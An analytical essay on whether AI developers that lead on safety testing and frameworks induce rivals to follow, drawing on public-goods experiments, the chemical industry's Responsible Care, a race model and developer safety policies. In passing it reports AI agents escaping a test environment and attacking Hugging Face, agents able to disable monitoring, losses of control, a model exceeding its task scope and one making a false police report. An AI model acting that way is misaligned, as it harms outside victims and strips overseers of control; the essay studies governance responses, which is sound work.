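A leader can also lower its rivals' testing costs. In the first example, each unit of effort cost B 1, and B wanted a total of 8. If A publishes a method that reduces B's cost to 0.8, B wants a total of 8/0.8, or 10. If the method halves the cost, B wants 16 and will supply that much even if A does nothing more.

Publishing findings may discourage other developers from testing. If developer A reports that a widely used safeguard is weak, developer B learns this without doing any work and may cancel its own study. If A publishes the tools it used, B can check its own safeguards at less expense. A developer that wants others to test more should therefore publish working test code along with its results, except where the details would help attackers.

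A could also do no testing itself and instead pay a share *s* of B's costs. B then supplies 8/(1 − *s*) units, and the best share for A is one-fifth. At that share B supplies 10 units, of which it pays for 8 and A pays for 2. A's payoff is 21.0, slightly more than the 20.8 it got by moving first and doing nothing, and B's rises from 8.6 to 10.4. If each developer can subsidise the other, they can reach the ideal total of 18. In Varian's model they would choose the rates that achieve this, with A paying five-ninths of B's costs and B paying four-ninths of A's.

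Competing companies are unlikely to pay for each other's tests, but they could jointly fund an outside evaluator that tests all their models. This would make tests cheaper to run, but it would not reduce what a company loses by acting on a bad result.

### Fairness and its limits

Many people are what economists call conditional cooperators, who will contribute to a public good if others do. In one version of an experiment by Potters and colleagues, both players knew that a contribution was worth 30 pence to each of them. If the leader contributed and the follower did not, the follower ended up with 70 pence and the leader with 30. If both contributed, each got 60. Fairness thus cost the follower 10 pence, and a third of followers paid it. Leaders therefore just broke even on average, because contributing cost them 10 pence but gave them a one-in-three chance of gaining another 30.

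Gächter and colleagues tested whether such motives would overturn Varian's prediction. They also used 192 students, who played 15 rounds in changing pairs. Each student divided 17 tokens between a private account and a shared one, which paid one member of the pair (the "high" player) more than the other (the "low" player). In theory, a pair would contribute 15 tokens in total if both chose at the same time or the low player led, but only 6 if the high player led.

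Pairs contributed 14.3 tokens when they moved simultaneously, 13.3 when the low player led, and 10.2 when the high player led. Varian correctly predicted which order would do harm but overestimated the harm. When first movers tried to free-ride, their partners often punished them by contributing less than self-interest would have dictated. About two-thirds of these punishments followed a first contribution of two tokens or fewer.

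In a second version, the high player gained so much more from the shared account that theory predicted it would contribute 15 tokens and the low player none, whoever moved first. Total contributions stayed close to 15 tokens in every order, but when the high player led, the low player free-rode almost completely. High players earned 1,164 points on average when they led and 1,321 when they followed. Followers were mostly unwilling to reward a generous leader, though they were willing to punish a selfish one.

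A developer that cares far more about safety than its competitors is in much the same position as this high player. Its example may not shame its competitors, because they know it would have done the testing anyway. Gächter and colleagues' results suggest asking the party that cares least to commit first, since that order never significantly reduced total contributions. In Nosenzo and Sefton's (2010) *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, people who could choose when to move avoided the order in which the high player commits to a low contribution. AI developers also choose their timing, so Varian's worst case may be rarer than the theory implies.

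Across the wider literature, leading by example increases contributions. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled experiments that compared groups in which one member contributed first with groups in which everyone contributed at once. Contributions were higher and better coordinated in groups with a leader, and the effect did not fade over time. A separate meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), also found a significant improvement. Followers contributed about 79% of what the leader did, so leaders gained less than followers, and few people were willing to lead.

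Results vary more across individual studies than these averages suggest. Yu and Kocher (2020) list five studies that found higher contributions with a leader and six, including the one by Potters and colleagues, that found weak or insignificant effects.

The usual experimental design also partly explains the favourable averages. In most public-goods experiments, a token in the shared account pays the same however many are already there, so a leader's generosity gives a selfish player no extra reason to free-ride. Leading by example did worse in Varian's model and in Gächter and colleagues' experiment, both of which build in diminishing returns. Diminishing returns seem the better assumption for research into new tests, because a second team that repeats the first one's work adds little. Testing one's own models is closer to the usual design, because a rival's tests of its own models leave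 most of that work undone.

Inequality between the parties makes them less likely to follow a leader. In *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity and Incomplete Information*, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007) gave group members different amounts of money. A leader still raised average contributions, but by less than in groups where everyone started with the same amount. When members did not know how much the others had, leading by example had almost no effect. A plausible reason is that nobody can tell whether a contribution of five is generous without knowing whether the giver had ten or a hundred.

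It is hard to judge how much an AI developer sacrifices for evaluation, because developers differ greatly in money, staff and computing power and don't disclose how much of each they could have devoted to it. A month of outside testing may be a sacrifice for a company racing to release a model, but not for one whose product wasn't ready. A leader could make its example clearer by stating what share of its computing budget goes to safety testing and whether the product was otherwise ready to sell.

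Setting an example may also add little when a leader has stronger tools. Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann gave some leaders the power to reward or punish group members, and found that when leaders had this power, contributing first did not raise contributions any further. A government that can fine developers or withhold contracts may therefore gain little from also setting an example, though a developer can rarely do either to its competitors.

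The students in all these experiments played for small sums and weren't competing for customers. A follower who contributed lost a little money but did not give their partner a larger market share. The experiments are good evidence that people respond to one another's contributions, but much weaker evidence about how large companies respond when contributing could mean losing their lead.

### A voluntary programme in the chemical industry

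Chemical companies faced a more realistic version of the problem. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. A few years later, the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In its first decade, the programme had no compulsory outside checks and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

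*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members with other chemical companies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

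The study doesn't prove that Responsible Care had no effect. Non-members may have cleaned up partly because the programme raised expectations of everyone, in which case comparing them with members would miss some of its influence. Members and non-members alike may also have felt shamed by the emissions reports. Responsible Care was a trade association's programme that many companies joined together, so it is a better test of whether followers keep their promises than of whether one company's sacrifice attracts them.

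The chemical industry is a closer comparison for AI than any laboratory game. In both industries, large companies compete for customers but share a reputation, and one company's accident can bring stricter laws for all. Careless companies in both also have a reason to join a respectable programme. The main difference is that a follower that adopted a leader's standard in name only would be harder to catch in AI. King and Lenox could detect the members' slow progress because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. AI developers publish no comparable yearly figure for the risk their models create.

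## What does leading cost an AI developer, and when does it give up?

An AI developer that leads on evaluation spends staff time, delays its products, exposes secrets and takes on legal risk, whereas the students who led in the experiments lost a few pence.

### Staff, computing and fees

Running a test is cheap for a large developer. The ten attempts in the AI Security Institute's hacking test used at most a billion tokens in total. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the whole test would cost at most $10,000.

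Acting on a test result costs more than running the test. Anthropic (2026) says it could introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gives no amount. These safeguards, which it activated in May 2025, mainly guard against people who want to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that one version of its classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7%, which would be a large expense for a company with millions of users.

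Skilled staff may be scarcer than computing power. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company at first required a full assessment every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

Evaluators' fees are harder to find because they are in private contracts. METR charges nothing, but even a free evaluator takes up the time of the engineers who answer its questions.

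### How much delay does testing cause?

A developer can lose its lead by delaying releases for testing. Suppose it is 17 weeks ahead and spends 6 weeks testing each new model, while its rivals skip the tests and otherwise work at the same speed. If all work on the next model waits until testing ends, the delays add up. The lead falls to 11 weeks at the first release and 5 at the second, and by the third the developer is a week behind.

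Few developers would stop everything this way. They can test early versions while training continues, or start on the next model while evaluators examine the last one.

| Release | Lead if all work waits | Lead if 4 of the 6 weeks overlap with development | Lead if only the release waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing begins | 17 weeks | 17 weeks | 17 weeks |
| First | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| Second | 5 | 13 | 11 |
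| Third | −1 | 11 | 11 |

With the overlap, the lead lasts until the ninth release. In the last column, customers get every model six weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow because development doesn't stop.

The leader also keeps its lead longer if its rivals test even a little. If all other work waits during testing but the rivals spend 3 weeks on tests of their own, the leader loses only 3 weeks per release and stays ahead until the sixth. How long the lead lasts also depends on the time allowed for outside testing. If no other work overlapped with testing, the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes would use up a 17-week lead by the fifth release, while the five days OpenAI agreed to with SecureBio would use it up by the seventeenth.

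Testing in parallel has two drawbacks. An early version may lack an ability that the finished model has, and some of the danger comes before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Delaying only the release would not have prevented the attack. A standard that also restricts training and internal use brings the developer closer to the situation in the first column.

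A bad result can take up far more of a developer's time than the test itself. OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model went beyond the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Trade secrets

ITPro reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November 2026. Depending on the work, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). A competitor with the same access could skip a great deal of research.

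Anthropic limits this risk by contract. Its external reviewers may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they may publish criticism of the company's reasoning and its redactions in the public version. Reviewers still remember what they have seen, though, and an evaluator that several developers fund jointly would know confidential details from all of them.

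### Does publishing failures bring lawsuits?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate control. His main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. The opening of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) show where much of the evidence came from.

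| Evidence | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which announced it in July |
| More than 80 losses of control during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office |
| Agents that could disable monitoring | OpenAI reported it in October |
| More capable models being harder to supervise | OpenAI published the research in November |
| Similar attacks on other organisations | OpenAI and third parties identified them |
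| Assurances about monitoring and secure test environments | OpenAI made them in public |

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, but OpenAI volunteered only some of it. Bonta had opened an investigation and issued a subpoena, and he complains that OpenAI answered with blog posts and redacted messages. He presents this secrecy as a further reason for the suit. The deception charge also depends on OpenAI's earlier assurances, so a developer that reports a failure without having promised that it couldn't happen would be less exposed to such a charge.

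OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That supports Bonta's claim that such agents are dangerous, but not his claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that in September the company had also adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Rivals deciding whether to copy that policy can now see that it did not prevent California's lawsuit.

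Staying quiet may not have kept it out of court either. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites newspapers and broadcasters for the incidents it describes at the outset, including a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI has also faced political pressure to be more open, including from a coalition of state attorneys general.

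Bonta's suit is an imperfect test of how much a developer loses by being candid, because the attack had an outside victim that could have reported it anyway. A better test would be a suit over a worrying evaluation result that nobody would have known about if the developer hadn't published it.

It is also too early to say how much the suit will cost, because no court has ruled on it, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two OpenAI entities, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalty would be far larger if the court counted each misled user as a violation. The state also wants the company to surrender profits and change how it tests models, and a court order to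 test more slowly could cost more than any fine.

### What a leader gets in return

Influence over later law is the best-documented gain. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary frameworks, including its own, informed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that such frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. A law based on the leader's practice requires its rivals to take on work the leader already does. The leader still has some extra work. Anthropic, for example, had to write a separate compliance framework.

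The effect on customers is much harder to isolate. The accounting firm KPMG has made Anthropic's model Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. A developer known for caution can therefore win large clients, but KPMG may have chosen Claude for its price or performance rather than for Anthropic's caution.

The case that leading helps recruitment rests mostly on plausible reasoning. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and people with such worries may prefer a more careful employer. But they could leave if the developer breaks the promise that attracted them.

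Leading can also benefit a developer internally. Anthropic says its framework made safeguards a condition of launching a model, which pushed its staff to develop better classifiers. The company would have gained this benefit even if no rival had followed.

### A model of the race

Whether these gains can offset a lost lead depends on how much being first is worth. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three AI developers, or labs. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to customers. Each lab then tries to maximise

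*payoff = S × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)*

where *S* is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, *T* is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and *r* is a monthly discount rate of 0.25%. *B* is what the lab is worth without the commercial prize, Π is the value of the prize, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the payoffs of all three.

Going slower gives safety research more time, but a racing lab has two reasons not to. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and delay makes it less likely to win the prize. Let *κ* measure how much each month's head start improves a lab's odds, and let *π* be the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* labs, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by at least

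*Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%*

If a rule binds all three labs, one of them will still win the prize however slowly they all go, so a reduction of just 0.25% is enough to justify waiting another month.

In Gan's main scenario, racing labs spend 50% of their computing on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they spend 0.06% on this research and finish in 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe.

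If only one lab holds back, most of this benefit disappears. The values in the last column below come from applying Gan's formulas for finishing dates and the prize to his other results.

| The leader's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only the leader holds back | Risk if all three do | Leader's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
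| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A leader that almost stops its research gives up nearly all chance of winning the prize and achieves 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down somewhat, because each now has one serious competitor instead of two. But if the prize were smaller compared with the rest of the business, rivals would respond to a little restraint by the leader by speeding up.

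These numbers describe a scenario in which labs spend half their computing on capability research. Gan assumes that share and works out how strongly labs would have to compete for the prize to explain it, rather than estimating the competition directly. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If he starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. His method fails below about 12%, because labs would exceed the 50% share even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%, although Gan argues that the risk in such a rapid race should be higher than in general forecasts.

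The model also leaves out things that matter to a leader. In it, labs can't change their research share midway or respond to a rival's visible progress. It ignores revenue from customers, so labs earn nothing from a reputation for safety. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the race ends.

He applies the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. He concludes that it won't slow the race, since each lab still gains as much by going faster. Its audits could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety research. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing on safety, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would race harder and raise their capability research to 75%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26–34% of the improvement.

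Gan stresses that this falls far short of a common rule, which would reduce the risk to 4.1% with the same safety spending. But in this model, a leader that persuaded all its rivals to accept demanding audits would reduce the risk to 53.6%, slightly below the 57% it would achieve by almost stopping its own research, and it would keep its one-in-three chance of the prize. The model doesn't show whether audits would get labs to spend that much on safety, and the accord has no penalties.

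### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original framework of September 2023 once promised the kind of restraint that requires the greatest sacrifice from a leader. It required stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

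The pledge always had an exception. At first, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, released in February 2026, no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic now separates its own commitments, which it will keep regardless of what rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It keeps its ASL-3 safeguards and promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the danger. It now lists protecting models against theft by foreign governments among its recommendations for the industry.

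Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It promises to hold back such a model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with comparable models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. If only one rival makes an effective improvement that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to try to match it, but not to delay. Version 3.4, from July, still included an appendix on competitors.

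Anthropic doesn't say how many weeks make a lead significant. In the delay example where all work waits, a developer that set the minimum at 12 weeks would stop holding back after one release.

The company gives several reasons for the change. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had done little, and some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

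Anthropic gave up leading because of the disadvantages it expected, and because the followers it had hoped for at the higher safety levels looked unlikely to come. It does not claim that restraint had already lost it its position. It describes ASL-3 as manageable and writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

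### Are conditional promises more credible?

OpenAI had already said, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, that it might adjust its own safeguard requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

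| Policy | Starting point | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strong safeguards on high-risk models | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Existing safeguards, no general promise to pause | Anthropic has a significant lead, or all close rivals have strong safeguards |

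OpenAI's trigger is narrower than the one in Anthropic's 2024 exception because a release is easier to observe than a rival's progress towards a threshold. But OpenAI still has considerable discretion over what "comparable" and "meaningfully" mean.

Critics think Anthropic gave up something valuable. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas releasing a model along with a report that admits to high risk will not. This is Hermalin's point about leaders who do more than talk. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi sees the episode as a question of trust because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not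 to proceed when it would be dangerous. If rivals expect the leader to drop a standard, they have less reason to follow it.

Williams and Freund still came to accept the new version. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

A developer also has a strategic reason to make its commitments conditional. Suppose two developers, A and B, are in a Prisoner's Dilemma over how careful to be. If A promises to be careful whatever happens, B can race ahead. If A promises to be careful only as long as B is, B has to choose between both being careful and both being careless, which gives it a reason to cooperate. This works only if A can see what B is doing, so a leader has a strong interest in common rules for reporting and outside access.

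This argument supports the exceptions in OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's earlier policy better than it supports version 3.0. Developers that start with strong safeguards and lower them only when a rival does can all keep those safeguards until one defects. But if every developer first waits for strong evidence that all its rivals are careful, they can all go without strong safeguards indefinitely while keeping their promises. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a significant lead is the only part of the new policy that could break this deadlock, and it lapses once the race is close.

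## Did the first safety frameworks change what rival developers did?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 eleven other developers had published one too. Anthropic's leadership may not be why they did so, because Anthropic took the idea from someone else, the British government was asking developers for such policies, and many of the companies had promised at an international summit to write one.

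### From METR's idea to twelve policies

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states how dangerous a model it can handle with its present safeguards, and when it would have to stop until they improve. METR listed five components of a good policy: limits on what the developer can safely build, protections, tests that give early warning, a planned response (a pause if necessary), and ways for outsiders to check that the developer follows the policy. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer would stop only if tests found a danger. It wanted voluntary policies to serve as practice for later standards and laws, and did not expect them to be enough on their own.

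Although Anthropic released its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR explained the idea in public, it wrote in the policy that it had designed the commitments "in the spirit of" METR's framework. Anthropic says in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and that this motivated it to publish. The introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, a speech by Anthropic's chief executive, calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top".

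OpenAI followed Anthropic 90 days later with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to test their models for severe risks and to publish how they would do so. Of the sixteen, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

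Four more companies signed later. The newer edition of the comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), adds policies from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, bringing the total to twelve. So at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published a policy a year and a half after Seoul.

### How alike are the policies?

The table compares five of them. Anthropic's column describes its policy of July 2026, and the others follow METR's comparison of December 2025.

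| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking | Weapons, hacking, loss of control |
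| A threshold for biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Severe added harm, compared with a world without generative AI | The model "uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario | The model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions |
| When it tests or reports | Risk Report every 3–6 months, extra analysis for much stronger models | Every frontier model it plans to release, and major internal agents | New frontier models, and versions with meaningful new abilities | An early version, then further tests if that one does well | No schedule |
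| Outside review | Required for heavily redacted reports on extremely capable models; yearly check of procedures | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and testers are available | May share information with outside organisations | Outside experts "where appropriate" | Works with outside testers on safeguards |
| If a model crosses a threshold | Keep current safeguards; delay only in some competitive situations | Safeguards before release; at the top level, halt development until it has specified adequate ones | Continue only if it judges the risk acceptable | Do not release; at the top level, stop development | Do not release |

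Developers agree most about which dangers to cover. Eleven of the twelve policies cover chemical or biological weapons, and eleven cover hacking in some form. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has since removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations, so most of the developers that followed Anthropic now list hacking as a danger although Anthropic does not.

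The thresholds look similar but work differently. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare how much help a model gives against a fixed baseline, so a rival's release can't make their own models look safer. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Read literally, this could let a careless rival loosen Meta's threshold by releasing an equally dangerous model first. xAI uses numerical thresholds, which are easier to check but not necessarily strict. For example, one of its conditions for release is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie.

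METR also counts how many of the twelve policies contain each element. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven include protections against theft of the model. Capability thresholds, a testing schedule, and conditions for halting a release each appear in nine. Only eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. In general, fewer developers adopted the elements that could delay a product or produce unfavorable test results.

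Even these counts are generous. METR includes NVIDIA among the eight because the company refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though it does not say when a pause would be necessary.

### What developers have weakened since

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all among METR's eight developers, have also weakened or voided pledges to pause development on their own as they approach their red lines.

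Anthropic introduced a broad exception for reckless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted its own version six months later. If OpenAI relaxed its policy because Anthropic did, that would be good evidence of influence, and the dates fit to some extent. But OpenAI could also have got the idea from thinking about its own competitors, or from METR, which had recommended something similar in September 2023. METR suggested that a developer could continue if other developers posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

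OpenAI's clause came ten months before Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, so it cannot have been a reaction to that. The index doesn't show which of the other retreats came afterwards, so it leaves open whether other developers used Anthropic's change as an excuse, as Williams and Freund feared.

Developers have also changed less conspicuous rules. Anthropic stopped committing to tests chosen in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In May 2025 it narrowed the security requirements of its ASL-3 safeguards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees capable of such a theft added little to the risk. These changes may be sensible, but they make it harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken a promise.

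In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework. A similar danger, harmful manipulation, appears among the risk tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. OpenAI wrote that document to explain how it meets California law and the EU's code of practice, so regulation seems to have brought back what the company had dropped voluntarily.

Anthropic's newest practices have yet to spread. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy the reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which Anthropic grades itself. If rivals start publishing overall risk assessments in the same format, with details that no law requires, the case that Anthropic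 influenced them will be much stronger than it is for the original frameworks.

### Signs of copying

Some followers seem to have worked from Anthropic's text. The clearest example is Naver, a South Korean internet company, which aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. Anthropic's first policy also set a three-month interval and a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the point of danger. Naver uses the sixfold figure for a different purpose, but it is an unusual number for two companies to choose independently. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, but Naver's policy still had them in METR's comparison 14 months later.

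Microsoft's policy resembles Anthropic's six-month rule, which replaced an earlier three-month rule. Under both, the developer checks for improvements made since a model's initial training, such as better tools and fine-tuning (additional training for particular tasks).

Developers also drew on frameworks other than Anthropic's. Microsoft grades dangers as low, medium, high or critical, which is closer to OpenAI's vocabulary than to Anthropic's. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is very close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Magic, a small coding company, lists "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's term for an AI system's ability to acquire resources and copy itself. Magic could have taken the term from METR or from Anthropic's first policy, which also used it.

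Borrowed wording shows that a leader influenced what a policy contains, but it is weaker evidence that the policy would not have existed without that leader. A company that has to write a safety framework by a deadline will look at the ones already published. If Anthropic had published nothing, Naver might have copied OpenAI's.

### Would rivals have written frameworks anyway?

The most obvious alternative explanation is that METR, rather than the first frameworks, influenced rival developers. By September 2023 it was already consulting "several parties" about safety frameworks, and it predicted that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong one within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December. METR may have guessed well, or it may have known which developers were drafting frameworks.

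METR's *Featured Research* lists tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, carried out in partnership with the developers, as early as March 2023. In *Published company policies*, METR also offers developers help with their frameworks and links to example drafts, so some policies may be similar simply because the developers had the same adviser.

People also carried the idea between organisations. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing and language of its 2023 proposal, and he later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. That connects METR to Anthropic, but it doesn't show that anyone took Anthropic's practices to a rival.

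Governments were also pressing developers to adopt safety frameworks. Before Anthropic published its policy, several AI companies had made commitments, announced by the White House, to test whether their systems could replicate themselves. The British government advocated "responsible capability scaling" before its own summit in November 2023. The Seoul commitments that followed probably explain more of the later policies than Anthropic's example does. METR's comparison covered three policies in August 2024, shortly after Seoul, and twelve by the end of 2025.

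A public pledge didn't guarantee a policy, and at least eight signatories have none. Anthropic may have helped bring about the pledge itself, because it is easier to get sixteen companies to promise a safety framework when three of the best-known developers have already written one. If so, Anthropic influenced companies such as Naver and Amazon partly by making the Seoul commitments seem reasonable.

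The developers also had their own reasons to write safety policies. Nearly every policy covers weapons and hacking, dangers that any developer could have foreseen in 2023. But METR's advice and the published examples are a better explanation than independent concern for why so many developers chose the same form, a public document that ties test results to safeguards.

How much Anthropic influenced the eleven later frameworks remains uncertain. Its example could have been necessary for all of them, or METR and the governments could have produced them all without it, but the evidence fits something in between. Anthropic probably brought the frameworks forward and gave later developers material to copy, though several would probably have existed by 2025 even if it had stayed silent. Its effect on OpenAI is the hardest to judge, because OpenAI was its most direct rival but also had its own relationship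 with METR, faced the same pressure from governments, and gave its framework a structure of its own.

Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had no full published framework in mid-2026: the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. Anthropic's example had little visible effect on these companies. The index's reviewers criticise the Chinese companies for deferring entirely to government guidance and Mistral's leaders for playing down extreme risks.

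### Do developers act on their frameworks?

A rival developer can publish a safety framework without changing its conduct. One starting point for checking its conduct is the AI Safety Index, produced by a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The nonprofit's staff gathered public documents, test results and answers to a company survey on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the nonprofit averaged their grades.

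The three companies that published safety frameworks first also scored best in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 (both a C), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B− to F. This doesn't show that publishing frameworks improved the companies' scores, because companies that already took safety more seriously would have been more likely to publish early.

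xAI shows how little a framework can mean. METR credits it with thresholds and with conditions for halting a release. The index's reviewers say that no procedure connects a breach of a threshold to the decision to release, so the thresholds don't really bind the company. They also found no results from xAI on whether its models can do AI research. It fell from fourth place to seventh. Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care without cleaning up any faster followed in much the same way.

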